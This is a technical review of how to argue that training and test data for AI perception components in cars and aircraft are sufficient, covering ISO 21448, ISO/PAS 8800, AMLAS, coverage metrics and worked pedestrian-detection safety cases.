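A detector can miss a stop sign in low sun even when the camera, computer and software all work as designed. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, while ISO 21448, the standard for the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards from the limits of a working system or from foreseeable misuse. Teams that follow ISO 21448 search for *triggering conditions*, features of a scenario that expose such a limit and lead to hazardous behaviour.

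ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the team knows about them. When the team discovers that low sun blinds the detector, an unknown unsafe scenario becomes a known one. The team can then make it safe with better data or another sensor, or exclude it from the ODD. The standard accepts that some unknown unsafe scenarios will remain and requires an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

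A hazard can be overlooked under one standard, but not the other, because exposure to it is low. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), also from Qualcomm, analyses an assistant that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. In the scenario, the car is on a similar road close to a motorway. The software wrongly places it on the motorway and offers the feature, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

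An ISO 26262 rating combines severity, exposure and controllability. The paper gives this hazard middling severity and controllability and low exposure, which puts it in the lowest class, "quality management", with no safety integrity level. Medium exposure would put it in a higher class. The first screening under ISO 21448 does not use exposure. Severity and controllability are both above zero, so the team has to assess the remaining risk.

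### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for data

ISO/PAS 8800 extends these two standards to vehicle components that use AI. ISO published it in 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification, which needs less consensus than a full international standard and which ISO must eventually convert or withdraw. The 2026 paper by Abbaspour and colleagues cites the 2024 edition.

The specification describes a life cycle for data sets. A team derives data requirements from the component's safety requirements and its ODD, designs the data set, and then collects and labels the data. The team then verifies and validates the data set and maintains it as roads and vehicles change. During the requirements, design and implementation phases, the team also runs safety analyses to find *insufficiencies*, such as a lack of night images for a car that drives at night. Each insufficiency found leads to a new requirement.

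Checking data against their requirements is called verification in ISO/PAS 8800 but data validation in AMLAS. In ISO/PAS 8800, validation means confirming that the data suit their intended use, which is closer to G3.2.

AMLAS lists four properties of data, and ISO/PAS 8800 lists nine: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Temporality covers the age of the data. Independence means that information doesn't leak between data sets, as it does when neighbouring frames of one video are in both the training and the test data. The longer list gives reviewers more to check, but neither list can supply a missing dimension.

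Abbaspour and colleagues (2025) looked for published evidence of the nine properties in well-known driving data sets. For KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, they found only partial evidence of completeness, because the publications state no explicit coverage targets. Nobody designed these research data sets for a safety case, so a team that builds on them has to write its own targets.

### From a hazard to a number

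Ideally, an assessor could trace the reasoning from a hazard to a data requirement and then to something measurable. The two Qualcomm papers contain different parts of this reasoning.

For the hands-off feature, Abbaspour and colleagues (2026) start from a system requirement that the car use several kinds of sensing to confirm that it is inside its ODD. They then derive measurable requirements for the learned component that makes this decision. The component must be right at least 99% of the time in ordinary day and night driving, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. Its accuracy may vary by at most 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas and between dry and wet roads.

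These are proof-of-concept figures, and they don't fit together well. The component computes its confidence at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each computation counts as a classification, 99% accuracy permits 1,800 errors in that time, while the other limit permits one.

The choice of conditions is a more serious problem for the data. The hazard arose on a road close to a motorway, but the conditions don't include such roads. A team could collect balanced recordings from towns, suburbs and the countryside, in dry and wet weather, and still have almost no recordings of the situation that prompted the analysis. The next step, which the paper does not take, would be to require recordings from roads beside motorways, including some with position errors large enough to confuse the road with the motorway.

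Abbaspour and colleagues state data requirements in the 2025 paper but do not derive them from a hazard. One requirement is at least 10,000 fully labelled images for training and tuning. This is easy to check, since a set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 labelled fails, but 10,000 labelled images of one street in sunny weather would meet it. Reviewers are supposed to confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the ODD, but the paper includes no calculation to show this.

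Another requirement allows at most 70% of a pedestrian to be hidden. A data set in which every pedestrian is fully visible meets this requirement, but an image of a child who is 80% hidden behind a parked car does not. A team worried about children stepping out from between cars would instead need to require a minimum number of heavily hidden pedestrians.

Only one example in the paper follows a failure through to the new data collected to address it. Engineers suspect from experience that the system will mistake shadows for obstacles, so they generate images with difficult shadows and add them to the test data. But the paper later describes the failure as harsh lighting that hides pedestrians. Testing for false obstacles requires images of empty roads with dark shadows, while testing for missed pedestrians requires images of people standing in the shade. A data requirement, written after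 identifying the hazard and before generating the images, would have specified which kind was needed.

### Linking missed objects to crashes

Salay and colleagues propose a "linking argument" that connects a hazard analysis to a detector's test results through a series of probabilities. The hazard analysis may show that missing a stopped car is dangerous, and a test may show that the detector misses 5% of cars, but neither shows how a 5% miss rate affects the number of crashes.

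The top claim sets a limit on the probability that perception errors cause a crash at any given moment of driving. The team divides this limit among hazardous patterns, each of which pairs a driving situation with a sequence of errors that could cause a crash in it. For each pattern:

crash probability = E × M × C

E is the exposure to the situation, M is the probability that the dangerous sequence of errors occurs in it, and C is the probability that the sequence leads to a crash. The team calculates M separately for conditions that affect perception, such as rain or crowding, and weights each result by how often the condition occurs. The team therefore needs a representative test sample for each combination of situation and condition. Errors count against the detector only if they are part of a dangerous sequence.

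In their case study, Salay and colleagues consider a car with a laser-based detector approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. In the worst case, interrupting braking for 0.48 seconds, or about five frames, would cause a collision. The tracking software drops a vehicle only after nine consecutive misses, so the detector would have to miss the vehicle in at least 14 frames to cause a collision. The study's only special condition is crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, which make up 3.5% of the frames.

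| | Other scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on the miss rate, allowing for sample size | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting bound on the chance of 14 misses in one approach | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
| Contribution to M, weighted by exposure | 0.000011 | 0.000089 |

Crowded scenes account for 89% of the bound on M, although the detector missed a smaller share of cars in them than in other scenes. They contribute this much because the test set has only 67 crowded frames, too few to rule out a miss rate of 11%. With as many crowded frames as other frames and the same measured miss rate, crowded scenes would contribute less than 5%. Engineers can therefore use the argument to identify the condition in which more test data would lower the bound most, which they can't do with a taxonomy.

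The final bound is still weak. At 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, with the car travelling 1.11 metres per frame, it allows about one crash every 5,000 kilometres from this hazard alone. It is weak partly because of deliberately cautious assumptions, such as that every dangerous sequence ends in a crash.

In another respect, the calculation is too optimistic. It treats misses in successive frames as independent, and Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for unusual cars, which a detector may miss every time. If one stopped vehicle in 1,000 were of a type the detector never recognises, M would be at least 0.001, ten times the calculated bound. The study has no condition for unusual vehicles, so they would fall under "other scenes", where one would expect only one or two among the 1,479 test frames.

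The linking argument also includes a residual claim about crashes that fit none of the listed patterns. The authors suggest basing it on a US classification of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves 0.6%. This assumes that automated cars crash in the same situations as human drivers, which is doubtful for perception errors. An automated car might brake hard because it mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, which people rarely do. The case study gives no value for the residual.

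### Deriving the conditions from recordings

In all these methods, people first propose the conditions. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), Christensen, Köster and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center propose starting from recordings instead. They argue that experts can often state the range of each condition but not how the conditions depend on one another. For example, an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility. If experts specify only separate ranges, the ODD includes combinations that never occur.

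Their method treats each recorded situation as a point in a space with one axis per measured condition. It surrounds each point with a bell-shaped function, which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. For any new situation x, it combines the values a₁, a₂ and so on from all the recorded points:

a(x) = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ)

If two recorded points each contribute 0.5 and the rest contribute nothing, a(x) is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The situation is inside the ODD if a(x) reaches a threshold, which the team sets using held-back recordings. If the team knows of situations that should be outside the ODD, the method narrows the nearby functions until those situations fall well below the threshold.

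The method merges near-identical recordings, and the number of visits doesn't affect the shape of the ODD. A combination of conditions that a vehicle met once can therefore count as much as one it met a thousand times. An expert might never have thought of the rare combination, or might have wrongly dismissed it as impossible.

Recordings can miss relevant conditions too. If no vehicle has recorded a child running into the road, the method has no data point for that situation, whereas any competent hazard analysis would include it. Someone also has to choose the axes, and if the recordings include temperature and rain but not dirt on the lens, the derived ODD can't include dirt.

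The argument also risks being circular if a team derives the ODD from its development data, because those data then cover the ODD almost by definition. This would be acceptable for a vehicle that can detect when it leaves the recorded conditions and stop safely, but not for one that has to drive on whatever road its passengers choose. Christensen and colleagues validated the method on synthetic data and an aviation case, so its value for road driving is unproven.

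### How teams write requirements in practice

Interviews suggest that practice is less orderly than the standards. *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, by Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, reports seven group interviews held in 2021 and 2022 with 19 people from five companies, recruited through the Swedish automotive industry. ODDs came up in every session. One interviewee described sorting camera data by ODD conditions to find out what was missing. Interviewees also considered edge cases critical to safety, and the paper notes that a team can miss these if it studies only the distribution of its data.

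Seventeen of the 19 participants discussed how to break requirements down, and deriving requirements for the data was particularly difficult. One engineer could estimate how accurate a function had to be but not how precise the labels had to be, because that depends on how the software uses them. Another expected to begin with a rough set of requirements and learn from road tests how the vehicle should behave.

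*Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) analyses the same interviews, so its results are not independent confirmation. It reports that companies lack common metrics for variation in a data set and that data selection is often opaque. At a workshop with 25 participants, data selection received the most votes among the data topics and data variation came second. The reported percentages correspond to about six and five of the 46 votes, so the order means little.

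A later study, *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), found similar problems with labelling rules. It drew on 19 interviews in 2024 and 2025 with 20 people from six companies and four research organisations. Teams often revised their rules only after labellers met a question the rules didn't cover, such as whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. One interviewee called the definition of labelling requirements "mostly an ad hoc process" that develops alongside data collection. One team skipped early planning to save money and later had poor coverage of edge cases.

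Both research groups chose participants for their expertise, so the interviews show what goes wrong but not how often. They still give an assessor a reason to ask for a requirement's history. Adding a condition after discovering a new hazard is good practice, and ISO 21448 depends on it. If a team drops a condition because it couldn't find enough images, the data will meet the remaining requirements, but G3.2 becomes harder to defend.

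### When to stop looking

Finding one missing condition proves that a list is incomplete, but a review that finds none is much weaker evidence that the list is complete, because the reviewers may have the same blind spots as the people who wrote it. This is also true of formal inspections, such as those that the developers of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking demonstrator, carried out on their requirements.

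The best way to look for missing conditions is to combine methods that fail for different reasons. For example, recordings can reveal combinations of conditions that experts did not think of, and experts can name events that have never been recorded. The overlap between two methods also gives a rough estimate of how many conditions both have missed. Suppose that a taxonomy review finds 40 relevant conditions and a CV-HAZOP finds 30, of which 24 are the same. The HAZOP has found 60% of the conditions in the review. If its 30 conditions are also 60% of all relevant conditions, there are about 50 in total. The two methods have found 46 between them, so about four remain.

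This estimate assumes that the methods are independent and that every condition is equally easy to find. But the same engineers may apply both methods after reading the same taxonomy, and every method tends to miss obscure conditions. The true number of missing conditions is therefore probably higher than four. The estimate also does not measure risk, and one of the missing four could matter more than the other 46.

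Monitoring vehicles after release can reveal conditions that no analysis predicted, but only after a vehicle has encountered them and somebody has noticed that the detector handled them badly. The team therefore also needs evidence before release that the conditions it has missed are rare or do little harm, and a list of known conditions can't provide that.

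## Evidence from counting which conditions the data contain

Once a team has a list of conditions, or combinations of conditions, it can calculate *coverage*, the share of them that appear in its data. Teams can use this figure to support the completeness claim, G3.5, in the AMLAS pattern. Unlike an expert's opinion, the figure is reproducible, because anyone who has the labels and the list should get the same number.

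### How to measure coverage

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, describe a full procedure for aircraft systems, and Hawkins and colleagues sketch a similar one for road signs. The main steps are:

1. Choose the dimensions of variation, such as weather and time of day.
2. Divide each dimension into a finite number of levels.
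3. Exclude combinations of levels that cannot occur.
4. Label every sample with its level on each dimension.
5. Count the samples in each cell, where a cell is one combination of levels.
6. List the empty cells, and either collect data for them or justify leaving them empty.

A team can change its coverage figure at steps 2 and 3 without adding images. Suppose every sign in a data set is either fully visible or 10% hidden. If the team uses eight levels of occlusion, from 0% to 70%, the images cover two of the eight, or 25%. If it uses only "fully visible" and "partly hidden", they cover both, or 100%.

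This is why AMLAS requires teams to justify their levels. The best justification would draw on how the detector performs. If it works about equally well on signs that are 10% and 20% hidden, one level can contain both, but if it starts to miss signs at 45%, the team needs narrow levels around that point. Stefani and colleagues recommend narrower levels where a parameter has more influence on safety, but in their case study they assume that this influence is constant, so all the levels of a parameter have the same width.

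A level's name can also mislead. In Britain, late afternoon is dark in December and bright in June, so images labelled "late afternoon" may all be bright if they come from one summer. If light is what affects the camera, the team should define levels by measured brightness, as Stefani and colleagues suggest for times of day.

Excluding a combination at step 3 removes it from the total, so every exclusion needs a reason. A combination that puts a car in the second lane of a one-lane road is impossible, so it needs no data. Low probability is a much weaker reason. Stefani and colleagues would let a team filter out combinations of negligible probability if the certification authority agrees. On the road, such a filter could remove the rare scenarios that matter most to the safety case. It would be safer to list impossible and improbable combinations separately and to judge the improbable ones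 by both their exposure and the harm they could cause.

Even an exclusion based on physics can remove dangerous states. Stefani and colleagues study VerticalCAS, an experimental neural network that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They exclude all states in which the two aircraft are moving apart vertically, because they consider these not critical. But they also set the vertical threshold for a near mid-air collision at 100 feet. Suppose one aircraft is 30 feet below the other and descending at 120 feet per minute, ten seconds before they are closest. The gap grows by only 20 feet, so they pass 50 feet apart. The rule therefore excludes a state that leads to the near mid-air collision the system is supposed to prevent.

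### A road-sign example

Hawkins and colleagues imagine a system that sorts road signs into 43 classes. They list seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion, which gives 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might reveal, for example, that the data contain no 40 mph sign that is half hidden, in light rain, early in the morning. They accept that for most practical systems the data can't cover every combination, and the team then has to justify the gaps.

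A team can also count smaller combinations. The example has only 65 single levels (43 + 7 + 7 + 8) and 1,107 pairs, such as a 40 mph sign in light rain, or light rain in the early morning. The table shows these counts and how they change if the team adds a fifth dimension, dirt on the lens, with four levels.

| | Four dimensions | With lens dirt added |
|---|---|---|
| Single levels | 65 | 69 |
| Pairs | 1,107 | 1,367 |
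| Triples | 7,315 | 11,743 |
| Full combinations | 16,856 | 67,424 |
| Fewest images that can contain every pair | 344 | 344 |

The last row follows from the two largest dimensions. If each image shows one sign at one level of occlusion, covering all 43 × 8 = 344 pairs of sign and occlusion takes at least 344 images. The team can cover all the other pairs with the same images by choosing their time and weather carefully. These images fill at most 344 of the 16,856 full combinations and leave 98% empty. After the team adds lens dirt as a dimension, 344 well-chosen images can still contain every pair, but they leave 99.5% of the full combinations empty.

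The general measure is *t-way coverage*, which *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines as follows:

t-way coverage = (t-way combinations that appear in the data) ÷ (all valid t-way combinations)

A t-way combination specifies one level for each of t dimensions and leaves the rest open. Pairwise coverage is the case t = 2. Each combination counts once, no matter how many images contain it.

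The same paper defines a variant for comparing two data sets, which measures the share of the combinations in one set that are missing from the other. If the verification data contain 900 pairs and 45 of them never occur in the development data, the result is 5%. The team could use this to see which of its tests contain combinations the model was not trained on. It could also compare road recordings with the development data without first listing every possible combination.

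### Why pairs may not be enough

Pairwise testing comes from conventional software testing. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites empirical studies in which testing combinations of two to four parameters could find more than 90% of software failures. The paper adds that a fault may depend on more parameters than the tests combine, and that neural detectors may be sensitive to particular combinations of object properties.

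*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) gives an example of a neural detector run on scenes that differ only in vehicle type, vehicle colour and the colour of a pedestrian's trousers. With a blue vehicle and blue trousers, the detector found both the car and the pedestrian. When both colours changed to white, it missed the car. When the vehicle type also changed, it found the car but missed the pedestrian. Whether it found the pedestrian therefore depended on the vehicle. Few teams would include trouser colour among their dimensions.

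The guarantee also depends on how the team divides conditions into dimensions, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) points out for tests that combine altered images with altered text. In the road-sign example, weather is one dimension with seven levels: clear, light rain, heavy rain, light fog, heavy fog, light snow and heavy snow. An image can have only one of these levels, so no cell combines rain and fog, and a data set can fill all 16,856 cells without containing an image that shows both. Making rain, fog and snow separate dimensions with three levels each would give 65,016 combinations before exclusions, and pairwise coverage would then require an image of heavy rain in heavy fog.

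A team shouldn't use the pass rate on a pairwise test set as an estimate of a detector's reliability. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) describes an experiment in which pairwise, three-way and four-way test sets failed to reproduce the developer's quality figures for an object detector. One would expect a mismatch, because such sets ignore how often each condition occurs in operation.

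### Projection coverage

In pairwise coverage, a pair counts as present after one image. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, let a team require more. Experts give each level a weight, and the number of images that a combination needs is the product of its weights. If heavy rain and night each have a weight of 3, the data must include nine images of heavy rain at night. For every choice of k dimensions, the team compares the images it has with the images it needs:

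projection coverage = (sum of images present, up to the number required in each cell) ÷ (sum of images required)

If a cell needs nine images and has 50, only nine count, so a surplus of sunny photographs can't compensate for a shortage elsewhere. If all weights are 1, projection coverage is the same as t-way coverage with t = k.

Cheng and colleagues demonstrate the method on a small example with six conditions: the weather, whether the road curves, the number of lanes, the car's lane, whether there is a vehicle ahead, and whether there is an oncoming vehicle. The values of these conditions form 69 possible pairs. Starting from five captured images, their software repeatedly selects the combination that would fill the most missing pairs, and a driving simulator produces an image of it. Six generated images covered all the remaining pairs. But the conditions allow 72 full combinations, so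 the 11 images leave at least 61 of them without an image.

The saving grows with the number of conditions. Twenty conditions with three levels each have almost 3.5 billion full combinations but only 1,710 pairs and 30,780 triples. The paper gives 10,260 triples, apparently by mistake.

The weights turn a vague requirement for "sufficient" images into a number that a team can check. However, Cheng and colleagues leave the weights to domain experts, who may have no better reason to choose 3 than 30.

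### Situation coverage and formal ODDs

*Situation coverage* measures how many external circumstances developers have considered or tested, out of all those that could affect a system. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) use it to write requirements in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*. They list 22 factors that can degrade a car's camera image, such as a scratched lens, a misaligned sensor or low light, and give each factor two or three states. Each combination of states becomes a condition under which the detector must still meet its performance requirement. Developers could also require the data to include images of each condition, so that the argument for data sufficiency covers lens damage.

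The factors belong to five types, and the authors combine factors only within a type:

| Type of factor | Number of factors | Situations |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between manufactured cameras | 5 | 72 |
| Change over time | 4 | 36 |
| Usage | 6 | 108 |
| Environment | 3 | 12 |
| Interaction with other vehicle systems | 4 | 24 |

That makes 252 situations in total, whereas combining all the types would give more than 80 million. But the grids contain no combinations across types. Lens scratches come under usage and low light under environment, so no grid has a row for a scratched lens at night, where oncoming headlights might cause the most glare. Pairwise coverage of all 22 factors would include that combination and still need far fewer than 80 million situations.

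The count also depends on which combinations are excluded. The six usage factors have 144 combinations, which the paper reduces to 108. Excluding vehicle impacts that leave the camera in place gives this number, but a minor collision need not move the camera. The study is a position paper with no experiment, and its expert input is illustrative, so it doesn't show whether the resulting requirements would improve a detector.

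*Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (Rabe, 2026) describes a more formal approach, from doctoral work at the Technical University of Ilmenau, that starts by representing the ODD as a set of scenarios. Each scenario combines the movement of the vehicle and other road users with the surrounding conditions, such as a highway with at least 500 lux of light. Movement covers possible positions, speeds and paths. Logical rules exclude implausible scenarios, such as a car crossing a highway. A mapping then connects each scenario to the data points that show it.

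With this mapping, a team can check that every scenario has some data, that each has at least a minimum number of data points, and that the data are not biased towards some scenarios. The team can also identify data that match no scenario in the ODD. Rabe proposes removing data that are unnecessary for the ODD and collecting more for scenarios that have too little.

According to the abstract, this can substantially reduce a data set while preserving performance. But the paper leaves measuring the reduction and its effect on performance to future work on the driving data sets KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes. Until that is done, removing data on this basis is risky, because two images that match the same scenario may differ in ways the scenario doesn't describe. A team that discards one as redundant could lose its only picture of a sign with snow stuck to it.

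### Checking the distribution before the combinations

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects the data for a learned component to be both complete and representative. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, propose testing these properties by first checking that each parameter follows its intended distribution and then checking the combinations of parameters. They choose this order because correcting a distribution requires new data, which would invalidate an earlier check of the combinations.

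They carry out the first stage on VerticalCAS and on a horizontal version that advises pilots to turn. They use 1.97 million rows of data from simulated encounters, which they had produced earlier for other purposes. Each parameter needs a target distribution, preferably from real operation, but here they base it on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions. They then divide each parameter's range into bins and require at least one row in every bin. If the data pass, they use two measures to compare the share of rows in each bin, q, with the target share, p.

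One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p × log(p/q) over all bins. It is zero when the data match the target, and it grows quickly when bins that should contain data are almost empty. The other is Cramér's V, which the paper defines as the square root of the sum of (q − p)²/p. EASA's guidance also mentions the chi-squared test, but it was useless with so many rows because it rejected even the distribution of time to closest approach, which was almost perfectly uniform, as intended.

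| Parameter | Bins filled | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical: relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| Vertical: own climb or descent rate | 64.35% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| Vertical: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.001 (excellent) |
| Horizontal: distance | 100% | 0.02 (excellent) | 0.02 (excellent) |
| Horizontal: bearing | 99.41% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.28 (moderate) |
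| Horizontal: relative heading | 95.29% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |
| Horizontal: other aircraft's speed | 100% | 0.04 (excellent) | 0.02 (excellent) |
| Horizontal: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.002 (excellent) | 0.006 (excellent) |

Four of the eight parameters fail because some of their bins are empty. But counting filled bins is not enough. Nearly 90% of the bins for relative altitude contain data, but in most rows the two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other vertically, while the target distribution spreads over 2,800 feet in each direction. The target may be less realistic than the data, since Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that realistic encounters concentrate near small relative altitudes.

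Some of the figures need checking before reuse. The paper gives 100 bins for the parameters with empty bins, so the percentage of empty bins could only be a whole number. The "good" rating for altitude is also hard to believe. By the paper's formula, a V of 0.17 would mean that moving less than 9% of the rows to other bins could reproduce the target, which doesn't fit such a concentrated distribution. The discussion mentions also dividing by the degrees of freedom, which would make V about ten times smaller with 100 bins. If the reported V includes that division, the printed formula would give altitude a V of about 1.7, a clear fail.

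In a companion paper, Stefani and colleagues assess the second stage, completeness, for VerticalCAS. They reduce the full grid from 55,296,000 cells to 192,000 by ignoring the previous advice to the pilot and assuming that the other aircraft flies level. The 1.97 million rows fill 6,455 of these cells, or 3.36%. After the exclusions, 76,416 cells remain, of which the data fill 2,001, or 2.62%. Coverage falls because the exclusions remove more than two thirds of the filled cells but only about 60% of all cells. The software also lists the missing combinations so that the team can simulate them.

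Filling the grid may undo the first stage. Adding one row for each of the 74,415 missing cells would enlarge the data by less than 4% and hardly change the distributions. Adding thirty rows per missing cell would more than double the data and could change the distributions a great deal. A team that needs many samples per cell would do better to keep one set for estimating failure rates and another for testing combinations. The two papers also use different ranges for altitude and time, so they don't show one data set passing through both stages on the same grid.

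### From a few numbers to a camera image

The order of work and the list of missing cells both transfer to road data. A road team could compare its share of rainy images with how often it rains in operation before looking at combinations. It would have to do both checks because counting each condition separately can hide an empty combination, as with requirement DR5 for the road-sign detector.

A filled cell means less for camera images than for aircraft encounters. The few numbers that describe an aircraft encounter are the network's inputs, so two encounters in the same VerticalCAS cell differ by at most about 30 feet in altitude, 200 feet per minute in vertical rate and one second in time. A camera image consists of millions of numbers, and its labels fix very few of them. Two images of a 40 mph sign in light rain can differ in background, camera exposure, the age of the sign and much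 else.

Road images are also harder to label than simulated encounters. A simulator records altitude exactly, but a person or program has to judge whether rain is light or heavy. The method of Stefani and colleagues requires parameters that are continuous or can be ordered, and the 43 classes of road sign have no natural order. A simulator can produce a missing encounter on request, but a road team may have to wait years for heavy snow beside a particular sign or argue that a synthetic image is an adequate substitute.

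### Coverage in a learned feature space

A team can look for variation that nobody listed by using the features a neural network computes for each image. These features are a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and images that the network treats as similar have similar features. The team can group the images by their features and count the images in each group, or look for regions of the feature space with few images. Signs with snow on them might form a separate small group even though nobody listed snow as a dimension.

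Several methods can measure how well data fill such a space. According to the review by Stefani and colleagues, drawing a boundary around all the samples ignores holes inside it. Drawing a sphere around each sample can give coverage above 100%, depending on the radius. Estimating sample density is better at finding sparse regions.

The main problem is that a feature space is hard to interpret. An empty region may correspond to a missing road condition or to no possible image at all, whereas an empty cell in an ordinary grid has a name, such as "heavy rain at night", so a team knows what to record. Stefani and colleagues warn that the network may also place very different scenes close together, or similar ones far apart. If it has learned to ignore snow, snowy signs will not stand out from other signs. Retraining changes the features, so the coverage figure can change while the data stay the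 same. A condition also cannot form a group until the data set or later recordings include at least one image of it.

Other measures count which of the network's internal units, or neurons, the data activate. Cheng and colleagues doubt that such coverage has a direct benefit, because engineers can't assign a meaning to an individual neuron. *M$^3$-Test* cites an evaluation in which raising neuron coverage didn't necessarily lead to finding more defects. Feature-space methods are therefore more useful for suggesting images for people to inspect than for supporting a claim that the data are complete with a percentage.

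### Letting a model label the conditions

Filling in a grid for a million images by hand is expensive. Vision-language models, which take an image and a written instruction and answer in text, could do much of this work. They don't need special training for each condition, so if a hazard analysis reveals a new one, the team can add it to the instruction and search its whole archive again.

Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested four such models on 232 road conditions, from lane markings to weather, with ten images of each. Recall, the share of images for which the model reported the correct condition, was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for GPT-4o, 0.67 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.45 for Molmo-72B. The instructions made a large difference, and GPT-4o's recall was only 0.40 when it received all the conditions in one list. It did best when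 the researchers split the task among five "experts", such as one for signs and one for weather, and asked each to reason step by step.

Each test image had a label only for its main condition, so Ünal and colleagues could not count false labels on this set. They counted them instead on Mapillary Vistas, a public collection of street images with fewer and more familiar categories. The share of labels that were correct ranged from 0.46 for Molmo-72B to 0.82 for GPT-4o. They consider the models not reliable enough to use on their own in a vehicle, but good enough for offline work under human supervision. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

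False labels are especially harmful to counts of rare conditions. Suppose a condition occurs in 100 of a million images. A model with a recall of 0.73 finds 73 of them. If it also wrongly reports the condition in 0.1% of the other images, it adds about 1,000 false labels, so 93% of the images in that cell don't belong there. The cell would look well filled even if the data contained no true examples. But a person can check 1,073 images in a day or so, but not a million, so the model is useful for finding candidates as long as somebody checks them before counting them. Checking the candidates won't recover the 27 images that the model missed.

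In principle, a model could also describe images freely and mention conditions nobody had listed. Ünal and colleagues gave the models a fixed vocabulary, so their results don't show how well free description would work.

### What a full grid leaves open

Stefani and colleagues count a cell as covered after one scenario, and they call this coverage "necessary but not sufficient" for safety. It shows that somebody tested the region, but not that the model behaves correctly throughout it. In the earlier example of a 40 mph sign half hidden in light rain, early in the morning, a branch may cover the sign's lower half and leave the tops of the digits visible, or a sticker may cover the "4" completely. Both images belong in the same cell, and a detector that reads one correctly may still misread the other. The count therefore can't establish how many images the cell needs. Experiments are also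 needed to determine whether filling more cells produces a better detector.

Counting also can't reveal a missing dimension. Suppose a team fills all 16,856 cells of the road-sign example with images taken through a clean lens. Coverage is then 100%. If somebody points out that lenses get dirty and adds lens dirt as a dimension with four levels, the same images cover only 25% of the cells.

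## Evidence from worked safety cases

A worked safety case applies the data argument to one detector, from the choice of conditions to the test results, so readers can check whether the requirements, data and results are consistent. Two published cases about pedestrian detection are detailed enough to check this way. In the first, researchers compared a public data set with their requirements and found that it did not meet them. In the second, a team completed every part of the AMLAS argument, but for a detector that works only in a simulator.

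### A public data set and a British crossing

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) considers a self-driving car that must stop when a pedestrian is using a crossing. The car drives on UK roads in daylight and variable weather. When it is 50 metres from the crossing, its detector must find everyone on the crossing or within a metre of it. The detector may miss a pedestrian in at most one frame in five, and it must place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their true position.

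The 50-metre figure comes from a calculation that overestimates the braking distance. The calculation uses a speed of 60 km/h and braking that removes about 20 km/h per second. The car then stops in three seconds, but it covers only 25 metres because it is slowing down. It would cover 50 metres in that time if it didn't brake at all. The error is on the safe side, since the other 25 metres give the car 1.5 seconds to react. But it affects the data, because the distance determines how small the pedestrians in the images need to be.

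The authors use the safety requirements to derive 14 data requirements: five for relevance, five for completeness, three for accuracy and one for balance. They then compare the data requirements with JAAD, a public video data set that the AMLAS guidance also uses as an example.

| Requirement | What JAAD contains | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Types of crossing found in the UK | Crossings in North America and Eastern Europe, but no pelican crossings (a British type with push-button signals) | No |
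| Types of pedestrian found at UK crossings | Children and a man with a buggy, but no people with disabilities, umbrellas or waterproof jackets | No |
| Image format and camera position like the car's | Compatible resolution, with the camera just below the mirror instead of just above it | Yes |
| Range of environments and pedestrians | Snow, rain and groups of up to 11 people, but no fog, sunset or running pedestrians | Partly |
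| Range of distances, up to 50 metres and more | Mostly pedestrians very close to the car | No |
| Range of occlusion | Some pedestrians behind gates or cars | Partly |
| Effects of system failures, such as a scratched lens | None | No |
| Accurate boxes and labels | No information on how anyone checked the boxes | Unknown |
| Balance between features | No information on the number of samples per feature | Unknown |

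Most of these gaps are specific enough to act on. A team could film pelican crossings or people with umbrellas, but it could not have learned from the detector's average score that either was missing. Gauerhof and colleagues noticed the missing umbrellas by thinking about the British climate, and counting existing labels can't supply that kind of knowledge.

The verdict on image format is too generous. The paper justifies this requirement on the grounds that lenses differ in distortion and colour errors, but it compares only the resolution. It later mentions that JAAD's videos come from consumer cameras, not the sensors that autonomous vehicles normally use.

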